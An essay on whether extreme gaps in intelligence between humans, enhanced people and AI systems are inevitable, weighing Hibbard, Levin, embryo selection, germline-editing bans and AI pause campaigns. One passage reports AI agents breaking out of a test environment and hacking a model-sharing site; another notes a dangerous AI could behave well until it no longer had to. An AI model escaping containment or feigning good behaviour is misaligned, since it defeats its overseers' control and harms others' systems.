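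The fourth premise is doubtful if it means that no one could ever stop all the makers, but Hibbard doesn't claim that. He writes that humanity will probably not forgo AI because the benefits are so large, and he mentions two writers, Bill Joy and Bill McKibben, who think it can and should do so. The conclusion doesn't need such a strong premise, because a ban that stopped ninety-nine developers out of a hundred would still leave one who could make a new kind of mind.

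The conclusion is also very modest. Ana already shares her town with toddlers, dogs and chess programs, and technology will almost certainly add to the list. The four premises don't support the much stronger claim behind fears for her, which is that the gaps in intelligence will be extreme, will last for generations and can't be prevented. They don't specify how wide the gaps will be or whether the agents who fall behind will catch up. All four would be true in a world of ordinary people, slightly cleverer people and many simple devices such as thermostats.

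### Levin's wave of new minds

In *Artificial Intelligences*, Levin (2025) writes of the "inevitable arrival" of many unconventional bodies and minds, as humans modify living things and create new ones. Some people already have insulin pumps or cochlear implants, and in his Noema essay he expects humans to diverge into many kinds of hybrid within a decade or two. Some would have implants that improve their thinking, add senses or connect them to other minds, and they would live among robots that might contain human cells.

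That timetable is bold, given that insulin pumps and cochlear implants replace functions that people have lost or never had. Levin also doesn't estimate how far above the normal human range the later devices would take anyone, so his forecast is still mainly about differences in kind.

Levin doesn't find the prospect frightening. He uses the word "synthbiosis" for the effort to build mutually beneficial relationships between radically different beings that evolve together at different rates. He thinks such relationships are possible because all active agents pursue goals, can suffer damage, have unreliable parts, and want to understand a world of which they see only a part. He also compares new minds to children, whom parents have never fully understood or controlled, and who sometimes turn out cleverer than their parents.

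These similarities are a reason for sympathy, but they don't guarantee that both sides will benefit, since a wolf and a shepherd share all of them too. Children are a more hopeful comparison, but most love their parents, and few are so much cleverer that their parents can't follow what they say. In Mohseni's model, the weaker party benefits only if it has some leverage or the stronger party cares about it, and Levin relies almost entirely on care. He hopes that people will learn compassion for unfamiliar beings and that those beings will have compassion too, though he accepts that some possible minds are dangerous.

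He is also less attached to humanity's survival than most people who worry about gaps in intelligence. He says the best long-term outcome he could hope for would be for highly intelligent, creative and compassionate agents who surpassed him in every way to supplant humanity. Someone who shares this view has little reason to want agents to be nearly equal in intelligence, but Ana might want to know what would happen to her grandchildren.

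He also seems to use "inevitable" to mean only that new minds of some sort are certain to come, not that we can't influence which ones. He urges people to take responsibility for guiding change and to think about who they want to be "edged out by". That advice makes sense only if the outcome depends partly on what people do.

### When wealth buys intelligence

Hibbard, in *The End of Rough Equality of Intelligence* (2011), observes that natural humans are all about equally intelligent. An English speaker can learn French, for example, and most people have the same everyday skills. He thinks this will change once people's intelligence depends on how large a brain they can afford. People will then use wealth to buy intelligence and intelligence to earn more wealth, and this loop will produce large gaps in intelligence. The gaps might open between the people themselves or between the machines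 that serve them. He expects the most intelligent to speak languages that others can never learn, which will exclude most people from decisions about society.

In the later book, Hibbard says that the only way to get a high-quality mind at present is by luck, mostly genetic. He says this is why people from relatively humble beginnings can still rise to the top, and gives Bill Gates, Warren Buffett, Bill Clinton and Barack Obama as examples. Gates and Buffett are odd choices, since Gates's father was a prominent lawyer and Buffett's was a congressman. But the general point is fair, because rich parents can buy their children tutors and introductions but can't yet buy them a vastly better mind.

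He also compares minds with other manufactured things. The largest trucks, ships and computers are orders of magnitude bigger than the average ones, and he expects the same of minds once people manufacture them. A mining truck can carry several hundred tonnes and a pickup about one, so the comparison is a good reason to expect a wide range of intelligence. But it is a poor reason to expect runaway growth, because manufacturers stop making trucks bigger when a larger one would no longer pay for itself, and trucks can't improve themselves.

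The runaway part depends on the loop, and a loop of this kind doesn't always drive people apart. A simple equation illustrates why, although nobody has fitted it to real data:

dW/dt = W^b

Here W is a person's wealth, dW/dt is how fast it grows, and b measures how much being rich helps someone get richer. Dividing both sides by W gives the proportional growth rate, W^(b − 1). If b is greater than 1, this rate is higher for the rich, so the ratio of rich people's wealth to poor people's grows. If b is 1, everyone's wealth grows at the same proportional rate and the ratio stays constant. If b is less than 1, poor people's wealth grows proportionally faster and the ratio shrinks.

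Suppose that one person starts with 100 and another with 1:

| b | Time passed | Richer person | Poorer person | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 3,600 | 2,601 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 5 | 14,841 | 148 | 100 |
| 2 | 0.009 | 1,000 | 1.009 | 991 |

In the first row, wealth still helps people to get wealthier, as Hibbard says, but the poorer person almost catches up in relative terms, even though the absolute difference between them grows from 99 to 999. In the last row, the richer person's wealth would become infinite at time 0.01, which can't happen, so an equation with b = 2 can only hold for a short period.

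The value of b depends on how strongly spending raises intelligence and how strongly intelligence raises income. Suppose a person's intelligence is proportional to W^c and their income is proportional to the dth power of their intelligence, so that b is c times d. If c is 0.5, someone has to spend four times as much to become twice as intelligent. If doubling their intelligence doubles their income, then d is 1, b is 0.5, and the ratio shrinks. But if it multiplies their income by eight, d is 3, b is 1.5, and the ratio grows.

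High values of d are plausible in contests where the winner takes nearly everything. Hibbard's example is financial trading, where one trader's gain is nearly another's loss, so a slightly better mind could be worth a fortune. The value of c could plausibly be low wherever extra spending soon stops helping. Hibbard estimates neither number, so his loop shows only that divergence is possible. An enormous gap in wealth might produce a much smaller gap in intelligence. With c at 0.5, a person a hundred times as rich would be ten times as intelligent, though such a ratio may not mean anything.

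Other writers have reached conclusions close to the middle row. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* warns that present imbalances of power might grow and then become permanent after the arrival of artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do practically any mental work that people can. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* sets out the economic reasoning before responding to it. On this reasoning, AI would do all the work, including founding companies, so nobody could get rich through talent or hard work. Everyone would have about equally good AI advisers and earn the same rate of return, so anyone who started out a hundred times as rich as Ana would stay a hundred times as rich.

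This forecast of lasting inequality in wealth conflicts with Hibbard's forecast about intelligence. If everyone has about equally good advisers, the machines serving different people are about equally intelligent, at least at investing. Ana would stay poor for as long as this lasted, even though nobody was outwitting her.

The equation also leaves out taxes, charity, revolutions and inheritances that parents divide among several children. Hibbard allows for some of this. He thinks the most likely outcome is that intelligence will diverge widely and ordinary people won't be able to compete, but the most intelligent will be kind enough to meet their needs, so ordinary people can spend their time on family, sport and art. Other possibilities he lists include the most intelligent letting the rest perish and a successful effort to equalise everyone's intelligence. An AI that followed Rawls's theory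 of justice might make such an effort. So even Hibbard regards extreme inequality of intelligence as likely rather than unavoidable.

### What parents can buy now

Embryo selection is the closest thing to a market in human intelligence. Doctors who perform in vitro fertilisation usually create several embryos and choose which to implant. Companies can now rank the embryos by polygenic score, which adds up the tiny effects of thousands of genetic variants to predict a trait such as height or IQ.

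Selecting embryos for intelligence is expected to produce only small gains. Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019) estimated in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* that it would raise a child's IQ by about 2.5 points on average, on a scale where the standard deviation is 15. The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* puts the limit at about 6 points for parents who choose among ten embryos. That limit assumes a genetic score that explains 14 per cent of the differences in IQ, which the article calculates is the most the usual methods could ever achieve.

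Scores have improved since 2019. In December 2025, *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult 'polygenic g scores'* reported that a combined score explained 12 per cent of the differences in general cognitive ability at age 25. The variance in scores among siblings is about half that in the whole population, and the best of ten random draws is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. If a score explains a share R² of the differences in IQ, parents who choose the highest-scoring of ten embryos can therefore expect a gain of roughly 15 × √(R²/2) × 1.54 points.

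This formula is probably too generous, because a score can predict differences between families better than differences between siblings. Clever parents pass on their genes but also tend to have more books and money, so a score partly picks up the kind of home a child grows up in, which is the same for every embryo. *Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs for intelligence, cognitive abilities* notes that cognitive and educational traits show these family-level effects more strongly than others do. *Comparing Within- and Between-Family Polygenic Score Prediction* found in 2019 that predictions of IQ and school achievement were on average 60 per cent weaker within families. The size of this reduction varies between studies, so it makes sense to calculate the gain both with and without it:

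| Share of IQ differences the score explains | Gain if it works equally well among siblings | Gain if it works 60 per cent less well |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.7 points | 1.5 points |
| 12% | 5.7 points | 2.3 points |
| 25% (hypothetical) | 8.2 points | 3.3 points |

These are averages, and individual children would vary widely around them. If siblings' IQs have a standard deviation of 10 or 11 points around their family's average, a child whose parents expected a gain of 6 points would have a 95 per cent chance of scoring between 14 points below that average and 26 points above it. The child would be cleverer than a randomly chosen sibling only about two times in three. Predictions of height are similarly imprecise. Science News' *Why screening DNA for ‘designer babies’ probably won’t work* reports on a test of 28 real families, in which the child predicted to be tallest was the tallest in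 only seven. In five families, that child was shorter than the family's average.

Spending more doesn't help much either. The Infinitesimal calculates that choosing from ten embryos could gain a child about ten months of schooling, but gaining another ten months would take a thousand embryos. The c in Hibbard's loop is extremely small here, so a billionaire can't get much further ahead than a couple with ordinary savings.

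If a family gained 6 points each generation and married only into families that did the same, it might be 30 points ahead after five generations, or roughly 130 years. That gap would be enough to worry Wikler, but it would still be well within the range of people alive today. The estimate also assumes that the gains keep adding up, and nobody knows whether they would. Parents may also be paying for less than they think. Live Science (2026) reports that there is no agreed standard for when such predictions are accurate enough to use, and that companies are under little obligation to disclose which studies their services rely on.

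Gene editing or brain implants might one day make people much more intelligent, but nobody has shown that either substantially raises a healthy person's intelligence. The case for extreme gaps among humans therefore still rests mostly on expectations about technology that doesn't exist.

### How far apart AI models are

Companies, however, already sell machine intelligence in several grades. In late 2025, Anthropic charged a fifth as much for Claude Haiku 4.5 as for Claude Opus 4.5 to process the same amount of text. Haiku got its users worse prices in Project Deal, but it was good enough for many jobs, and people bought both. This is what we would expect from the second and third premises.

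It is harder to say how large the differences are. In the 2026 negotiation study, the most advanced models captured eight percentage points more of the possible joint value than the basic ones, and the basic ones wasted eight times as much. Both figures accurately describe the same gap, but neither measures intelligence.

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* questions whether any single scale could rank all minds. An AI system might fail at something obvious and still have outstanding general intelligence, and an excellent IQ test result would not show that it could do anything else well. Overall scores are therefore only a rough guide to how models compare. They can probably show that Opus is more capable than Haiku, but they are much less useful for predicting whether a model will outwit Ana in a particular deal.

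AI models also aren't known to be sentient. Levin says in Noema that he isn't claiming today's popular AI designs have anything like a human mind. If neither Haiku nor Opus feels anything, the difference between them is like that between a small drill and a large one, and it raises no question about how they should treat each other. It still matters to humans, because a person who owns the better model may gain power over a person who owns the worse one.

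### Catching up

Hibbard's forecast would be wrong if new abilities spread quickly to everyone. Mobile phones began as a luxury and reached most of the world within a few decades. AI may spread faster because some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run a copy. In 2025 and 2026, the best of these open models have been months behind the best closed ones.

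A lag of a few months sounds like near-parity, but whether it is depends on how fast the leaders are moving. Suppose that everyone else always has what the leader had six months ago, and that one can measure ability with a single number:

| The leader's ability doubles every | Leader's advantage with a six-month lag |
|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.2 times |
| 6 months | 2 times |
| 1 month | 64 times |

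If AI systems did most of the research that improves AI, progress could speed up greatly, and a lag that now leaves followers slightly behind might leave them helpless. But if progress slowed, the same lag would matter very little. Followers also need to afford the computers to run AI. A free copy of the best model would do Ana little good if she could run it for only ten minutes a day while her landlord ran a thousand copies around the clock.

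Diffusion would also equalise people's machines more than the people themselves. If everyone in the imagined country had an excellent artificial adviser, the ordinary humans might lose far fewer lawsuits, but they would still be much less intelligent than their advisers. The gap between people would have become a gap between people and machines, which might be an improvement, provided the advisers were loyal.

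### Convergence on the best designs

Technological progress may also end. Magnus Vinding, in *What might we infer about optimized futures?*, considers futures in which important technologies have become about as good as physics allows. He thinks such futures are at least somewhat probable, perhaps more than 10 per cent. If computing power keeps growing at its present rate and current physics is roughly right, it could reach its limit within about 250 years.

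Vinding expects advanced civilisations to end up with very similar technology, because they would all face the same physical constraints. Eyes have evolved several times, and human societies in different parts of the world invented farming and writing independently. He suggests that the best engineering solutions should converge even more strongly, though perhaps on a narrow range of designs instead of a single one, since improving a design in one way can make it worse in another. He stresses that all this is speculative.

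This would put a ceiling on intelligence, so followers could eventually catch up with leaders who had reached it. But it wouldn't ensure near-parity within a civilisation. Vinding mostly compares whole civilisations, and he says that even if everybody had practically the same device, they might have different numbers of them and run different software. A mind with a million perfect chips could therefore be more intelligent than a mind with one.

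Simple minds might also survive, even in a perfectly efficient civilisation, because they are the best design for simple jobs such as operating a door lock. Convergence therefore seems more likely to make minds similar in kind than in level of intelligence, which is close to the opposite of what the near-parity principle requires. Ana is not an optimised design, so if she remained an ordinary human, she would be further below the most intelligent minds than ever, although the gap would have stopped growing.

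### A singleton that sets the range

The fourth premise would be false if there were a singleton, which in Bostrom's use of the word could be a world government, a dictatorship or a dominant machine. A singleton could forbid anyone to build a mind above a certain level, raise everyone to the same level, or allow as much variety as it liked. The amount of diversity would therefore depend on what the singleton decided.

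If b were well above 1 in Hibbard's loop, the leading person or group would eventually own nearly everything and could stop others from following. Hibbard warns that AI could let a small group rule by force without needing citizens as soldiers, a need that has usually limited tyrants. Rapid divergence could therefore end diversity if the winners preferred neighbours who were no threat to them.

A more peaceful route would be for several powerful AI systems to merge their interests. Hibbard thinks there will likely be many highly intelligent systems serving different owners. Competition between them could go very badly for at least some humans, so the systems might conclude that they can protect their owners only by cooperating, and then share what they know and negotiate a common goal. If they kept to the agreement, they would behave much like a single agent. Owners who had no system at the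 negotiations would have to hope that someone else's system had represented them.

If the singleton were a superintelligent machine, it could make all its subjects equally intelligent, but the widest gap, between itself and them, would remain. A world government of ordinary humans would avoid this gap, but it would have to keep track of every laboratory and data centre capable of making a mind more intelligent than its members, for as long as anyone wanted to build one.

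## Attempts to limit the gap

Many governments have banned one way of altering people before birth, and AI developers have sometimes halted work on their own. If large gaps in intelligence are inevitable, such restraint should eventually fail wherever people try it, so a ban that lasts is some evidence that the gaps can be avoided. The strength of that evidence depends on how much people wanted to break the ban, since a ban on something nobody wants to do would last anyway.

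### The ban on inheritable edits

The Oviedo Convention, which the member states of the Council of Europe wrote in 1997, is the main binding treaty on changing human genes. Its Article 13 allows doctors to alter a genome only to prevent, diagnose or treat disease, and only if their aim is "not to introduce any modification in the genome of any descendants" (quoted in Charo, *Germline Engineering and Human Rights*). States that join may not make exceptions (Coghlan, *Heritable human genome editing*). The convention therefore does much of what Annas, Andrews and Isasi wanted their own treaty to do about editing, but for far fewer countries. Andorno, Baylis and colleagues counted 29 that had ratified it (*Geneva Statement on Heritable Human Genome Editing*, 2020). Neither the United States nor China is a party.

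The Center for Genetics and Society's *Assessing the Global Policy Landscape for Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* reports on a survey of 106 countries. Of these, 75 prohibited heritable genome editing, five of them with possible exceptions, and none of the other 31 expressly permitted it. In the United States, Congress has forbidden the Food and Drug Administration to consider experiments with edited embryos, so no clinic can get permission for a trial.

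In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of the first genome-edited children. Their father had HIV, and He had edited a gene called CCR5 in the embryos to protect them from it. Charo's list of the project's faults includes the lack of a compelling medical need, too little prior research and flawed consent. *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies* points out that China had forbidden such work only through guidelines, which are less enforceable than laws. He Jiankui still went to prison for three years, and China later made it a crime to implant an edited embryo.

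Many of He's critics wanted to delay heritable genome editing rather than ban it permanently. He had made his announcement just before an international summit on genome editing, and *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* quotes the organisers' response. They considered the risks too great for clinical trials "at this time", but also wanted to start planning a responsible route towards them.

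There are no reports of anyone repeating the experiment. That is a better record than the forecast suggested, but ambitious parents had almost nothing to gain by breaking the ban. Thousands of genetic variants each affect intelligence very slightly, so editing a few would hardly make a child cleverer and might seriously harm the child.

This ban can fail occasionally and still serve its purpose, because a hundred secretly enhanced children would be too few to form a ruling class, even if the enhancement worked. Charo notes that editing a limited number of people would barely change how common any gene is worldwide, and that mutation and the reshuffling of genes would continue to change the DNA of their descendants.

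The ban mainly harms families with inherited diseases. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe for making healthy babies* (2026) describes a woman who had most of her large intestine removed at thirteen because of an inherited condition that causes cancer. After several rounds of IVF, she and her husband found one embryo without the mutation, but she lost that pregnancy. Editing might one day help such couples without making their children more intelligent than others.

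### Companies that want the ban lifted

At least two American companies now hope to make inheritable editing safe enough to sell. Origin Genomics, in New York, tests gene editors on stem cells from donated embryos and aims to produce enough data to change Congress's mind. Its chief executive, Cathy Tie, told NPR that she only wants to help people have healthy children. The other company is Preventive, in San Francisco, whose co-founder estimated in 2024 that editing an embryo could cost as little as a few thousand dollars, according to Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance*.

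Others in the field are more ambitious. Undark describes a June 2025 meeting in Berkeley where about a hundred scientists, investors and would-be parents discussed embryo editing. Some were openly interested in making people smarter and stronger as well as healthier. The biologist Fyodor Urnov told NPR that the companies' real business is the "improvement" of babies. He may be wrong about their motives, but a tool that can safely repair one gene would make it easier to try changing fifty.

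A company can also leave the country. Bibaleze's *Otroci po naročilu*, which relays British and American press reports, says that Preventive has raised $30 million and has considered early research in the United Arab Emirates, though its founder says it does not currently plan to start pregnancies. International rules do little to prevent such moves. The World Health Organization published a framework for overseeing genome editing in 2021 and planned to review it after three years. *Navigating the human gene editing scene and proposing a new governance framework* reports that no review had appeared by the end of 2025 and describes the global system as fragmented and largely voluntary.

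In 2018 Charo argued that earlier fears about reproductive technology had not come true, citing embryo testing, which clinics still used almost only for serious conditions. This reassurance soon became outdated. By 2026 companies were screening embryos for IQ and height, and Charo told NPR she was very concerned about "genome-editing tourism".

### Calls to stop or slow AI

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published a letter asking developers to pause work on their most powerful systems for six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading developer announced a pause. In October 2025 the institute released a shorter and more demanding Statement on Superintelligence. Almost 65,000 people soon signed it, including eight Nobel laureates.

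The Statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that the work would be safe and under control, and the public strongly supported it, according to the full text in Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. The Statement would therefore permit a safe superintelligence if the public supported it, while someone who wanted near-parity for its own sake would have to object to even a perfectly safe one. A letter of July 2026 had a milder title, *Pacing the Frontier*. By October, leaders of the companies that build the most capable models were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

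Some developers held back in 2026, mostly after their systems alarmed them. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* that it then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September, it cancelled the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model over safety concerns (Pointer, 2026, *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*).

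These decisions probably cost OpenAI a good deal, so they are evidence that a company under heavy competition can stop for a while, but not that it can stop for long. Cancelling a release also doesn't necessarily narrow the gap. If a company keeps a very capable model for its own use, its staff have a better AI adviser than anyone else, and ordinary people fall further behind them than if everyone could use the model.

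The US government has declined to require such pauses. President Trump has opposed slowing AI down because he thinks it would give China an advantage. Instead, the major companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House that calls for internal and external reviews. Members of Congress from both parties have proposed stricter measures, but none is likely to advance soon, according to Pointer.

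This reluctance persists despite public support for a pause. In the summer of 2025, Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* asked 1,509 American adults, recruited partly by random sampling of addresses and phone numbers, whether they supported or opposed "a temporary pause on developing AI systems that can outperform humans at most tasks" until there was stronger regulation. About 67 per cent were in favour, 16 per cent were opposed and 17 per cent were unsure. Real support is probably somewhat softer, because the question attributed the idea to "some experts" and didn't mention any argument against it, such as competition with China.

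*Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for prohibition, found that 30 per cent of American adults said nobody should ever develop superhuman AI. Yet 67 per cent expected somebody to develop it, and only 23 per cent expected anything to prevent it. Many people evidently want restraint but don't expect it, and voters are unlikely to push hard for a policy they think is hopeless.

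### When a government would choose to stop

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that states might come to support a moratorium on superintelligence out of self-interest. In its model, stopping becomes a state's best strategy once the harm from losing control of AI is great enough.

Made-up numbers show how this could happen. Suppose that two states can each race to build superintelligence or stop. A state that races alone gains an advantage worth 10, and the one left behind loses 10. If both race, neither gets ahead. Each state that races adds five percentage points to the chance that humans lose control, which would hurt both states equally. One state's expected results are then:

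| Cost of losing control | This state's choice | If the rival stops | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Stop | 0 | −15 |
| 100 | Race | 5 | −10 |
| 300 | Stop | 0 | −25 |
| 300 | Race | −5 | −30 |

If the harm from losing control is 100, each state does better by racing whatever its rival does, and both end up with −10 when they could have had 0. At 200, the expected harm added by racing (5 per cent of 200) equals the advantage of 10. Above that, at 300 for example, each state does better by stopping whatever its rival does, so a race isn't inevitable, even between bitter rivals.

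However, as the paper acknowledges, governments act on their own estimates of the cost, so both must believe it is high to avoid a race. If one estimates it at 300 and the other at 100, the second will race. Trump's argument about China is in effect that falling behind is worse than the added danger. More public concern will not change American policy unless it changes that judgement or who makes it.

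AI is also much harder to restrain than embryo editing, because one developer who defied a worldwide ban and built a superintelligence would create the whole gap at once, and could then copy the system. However, training the most capable models currently takes enormous data centres, which are easier to find than a fertility clinic editing a few embryos.

### Delay and permanent prevention

A ban can delay something for a long time even if it is unlikely to prevent it. If a ban on superintelligence had a 2 per cent chance of failing each year, it would have an 82 per cent chance of lasting ten years, a 36 per cent chance of lasting fifty, and less than a 2 per cent chance of lasting two hundred. On average it would last about fifty years. Superintelligence would still be nearly inevitable under such a ban, but someone alive when it began could reasonably expect to live most of their life without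 superintelligence.

The yearly risk would rise if computers got cheaper or memories of a disaster faded, and fall if inspectors got better. To prevent superintelligence permanently, people would have to keep reducing the risk, and nothing in the record of embryo editing or AI comes close to showing that they can. The record does show that delay is possible, at least where the forbidden technology isn't yet very useful.

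Delaying the gap can be useful even if it doesn't prevent it. In Powell's bargaining model, a slower shift in power can make war avoidable and leaves the weaker side with a better share for longer. A delay would also give researchers time to work out how to make very capable systems safe. But it would postpone benefits too, and people may die of diseases that a more intelligent agent would have cured.

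### Enhancement for everyone

A society could help the less intelligent catch up instead of holding the most intelligent back. Hughes wanted to widen access to enhancement, as societies did with literacy, and Coghlan suggests that concern for equal access might eventually require states to provide genome editing. This approach would take only taxes from people, but it has no real track record yet because no existing enhancement makes healthy people much more intelligent.

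Even if one existed and everybody had it, the gap could grow. Suppose that Ana's ability is 100 and her neighbour's is 200, on a scale invented for the purpose, and that the state gives both of them the same free implant:

| What the implant does | Ana | Neighbour | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 200 | 100 | 2.0 |
| Adds 50 to anyone's ability | 150 | 250 | 100 | 1.7 |
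| Adds half of what a person already has | 150 | 300 | 150 | 2.0 |
| Adds 20 per cent for Ana and 80 per cent for her neighbour, who has other devices that work with it | 120 | 360 | 240 | 3.0 |

Ana is better off in each of the last three rows, and nobody has denied her the implant. But in the last row she has gone from half her neighbour's ability to a third. If the majority then writes leases to suit people at 360, she will find them harder to cope with than she did at 100 when most people were at 200. An implant that multiplies ability helps the strong more. One that does a task for its user, as a calculator does sums, might help the weak more, because they had the most trouble with the task. A government that wanted to narrow the gap would have to go beyond equal access, either by favouring the second kind of implant or by spending more on the people furthest behind.

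### Joining the machines

Brain-computer interfaces might also help humans keep up with AI. These devices record signals from the brain, usually through electrodes, and a computer translates them into commands or words. Elon Musk has long presented his implant company, Neuralink, as a way for people to avoid being left behind by machines. So far the devices have mainly helped paralysed people move a cursor or speak through a computer, which restores abilities that most people already have.

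The hope for implants rests on the idea that slow communication is what holds people back. Typing is slow, but reading and thinking can take much longer. Suppose an artificial mind writes a contract in one second, and Ana takes sixty minutes to read and think about it and five minutes to type her reply. A perfect implant would save her only the five minutes. The exchange would still take an hour, and a mind that didn't have to wait for her would finish thousands of contracts in that time.

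To remove the hour as well, the device would have to do the thinking. It would then be hard to tell whether Ana had become more intelligent or had merely acquired an adviser inside her skull. If the device persuaded her to sign, she might mistake its judgement for her own. She would also need surgery, and would depend on the manufacturer to repair and update something much more intimate than a phone. People might still gradually merge with machines and benefit from it, but a faster connection alone would do little to close the gap.

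### Raising animals

Brin and Dvorsky would extend the same generosity to other species. In passages that the religious magazine First Things quotes to ridicule them, Brin says that dolphins, apes, crows, parrots and sea lions all seem stuck under a "glass ceiling" at about the same level of thinking. Because species hardly ever evolve past it, he thinks humans might be selfish to keep the means of rising to themselves. Hughes sees uplift as a chance for humans to give up their monopoly on high intelligence, while Dvorsky wants animals to be social equals partly so that nobody can abuse them.

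No one has raised an animal's intelligence to anywhere near the human level. The magazine's writer asks how the animals would benefit, and whether anyone intends to uplift millions of them. Apes in early experiments would bear the pain and the risk, while most of the benefits would go to apes not yet born. Hughes's partial answer is that research on ape intelligence might at least benefit apes, unlike most research on them. He thinks this argument is stronger for genes and drugs than for brain implants.

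A partly successful attempt to uplift apes could be worse than a failed one. It might produce an ape that understood and hated its captivity but couldn't live safely anywhere else. Uplift would also add new levels of intelligence before it removed any, since the apes would have to pass through the wide range between chimpanzee and human intelligence. Even if it succeeded, it would not narrow the gap between humans and minds above the human level.

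### Hibbard's rule for very intelligent minds

The remaining approach accepts the gap and tries to control what the most intelligent agents do with their advantage. In *The Ethics of Artificial and Augmented Intelligence*, Hibbard generally supports access to technologies that don't endanger others, but he makes an exception for technologies of mind because he regards intelligence as the ultimate source of power. A human can know only about 200 other people well, but a mind that knew millions that well, and understood their dealings with each other in detail, could manipulate a whole economy or political system.

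Since he doesn't expect people to give up such minds, he would have democratic governments impose two requirements on any mind significantly more intelligent than a human:

- It must value the happiness of all humans, and not its own interests or those of a small group. It may also value making accurate predictions, because it needs to do so in order to learn how the world works.
- It must give enough weight to the long term that it doesn't pursue quick satisfaction at the cost of later harm, as a drug user does.

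Hibbard's rule covers enhanced humans as well as machines. Anyone could become far more intelligent, but only by agreeing to a change of values. This is stricter than Hughes's proposal to stop posthumans from removing their sympathy for others, because Hibbard requires much more concern for strangers than most people start with. Legal rights for AI systems would not change a system's values, but would give it a reason to keep the peace.

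Hibbard concedes that enforcement would be difficult. There are many sovereign states, and the technology will become easier to obtain. A mind that cares only about its owner is worth more to the owner than one that cares equally about his competitors, so every buyer would have a reason to get the first kind from a country without the rule. Inspection would also be difficult, since a dangerous AI could behave well until it no longer had to.

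He also expects augmenting people's intelligence to be much easier than changing their values. If so, people will for a time be able to do what the rule restricts but not what it demands in return. During that time, the rule would amount to a ban on augmentation, with the same problems as any other ban. No government has adopted the rule. The White House accord is voluntary and deals with how companies review their work, not with what a mind may want.

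Even if every very intelligent mind obeyed, "the happiness of all humans" could mean several things. If a policy makes nine people happier by 2 units each and Ana less happy by 10, total happiness rises by 8, and a mind that cared only about the total would adopt the policy. Hibbard presumably wants a mind that cares about each person, but then somebody has to decide how much one person's loss counts against other people's gains.

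His rule also protects Ana's happiness but not her liberty. A mind that sincerely wanted her to be happy for the rest of her life might reason, as Wikler's enhanced majority would, that she needs a guardian because she signs bad leases, eats badly and votes unwisely.
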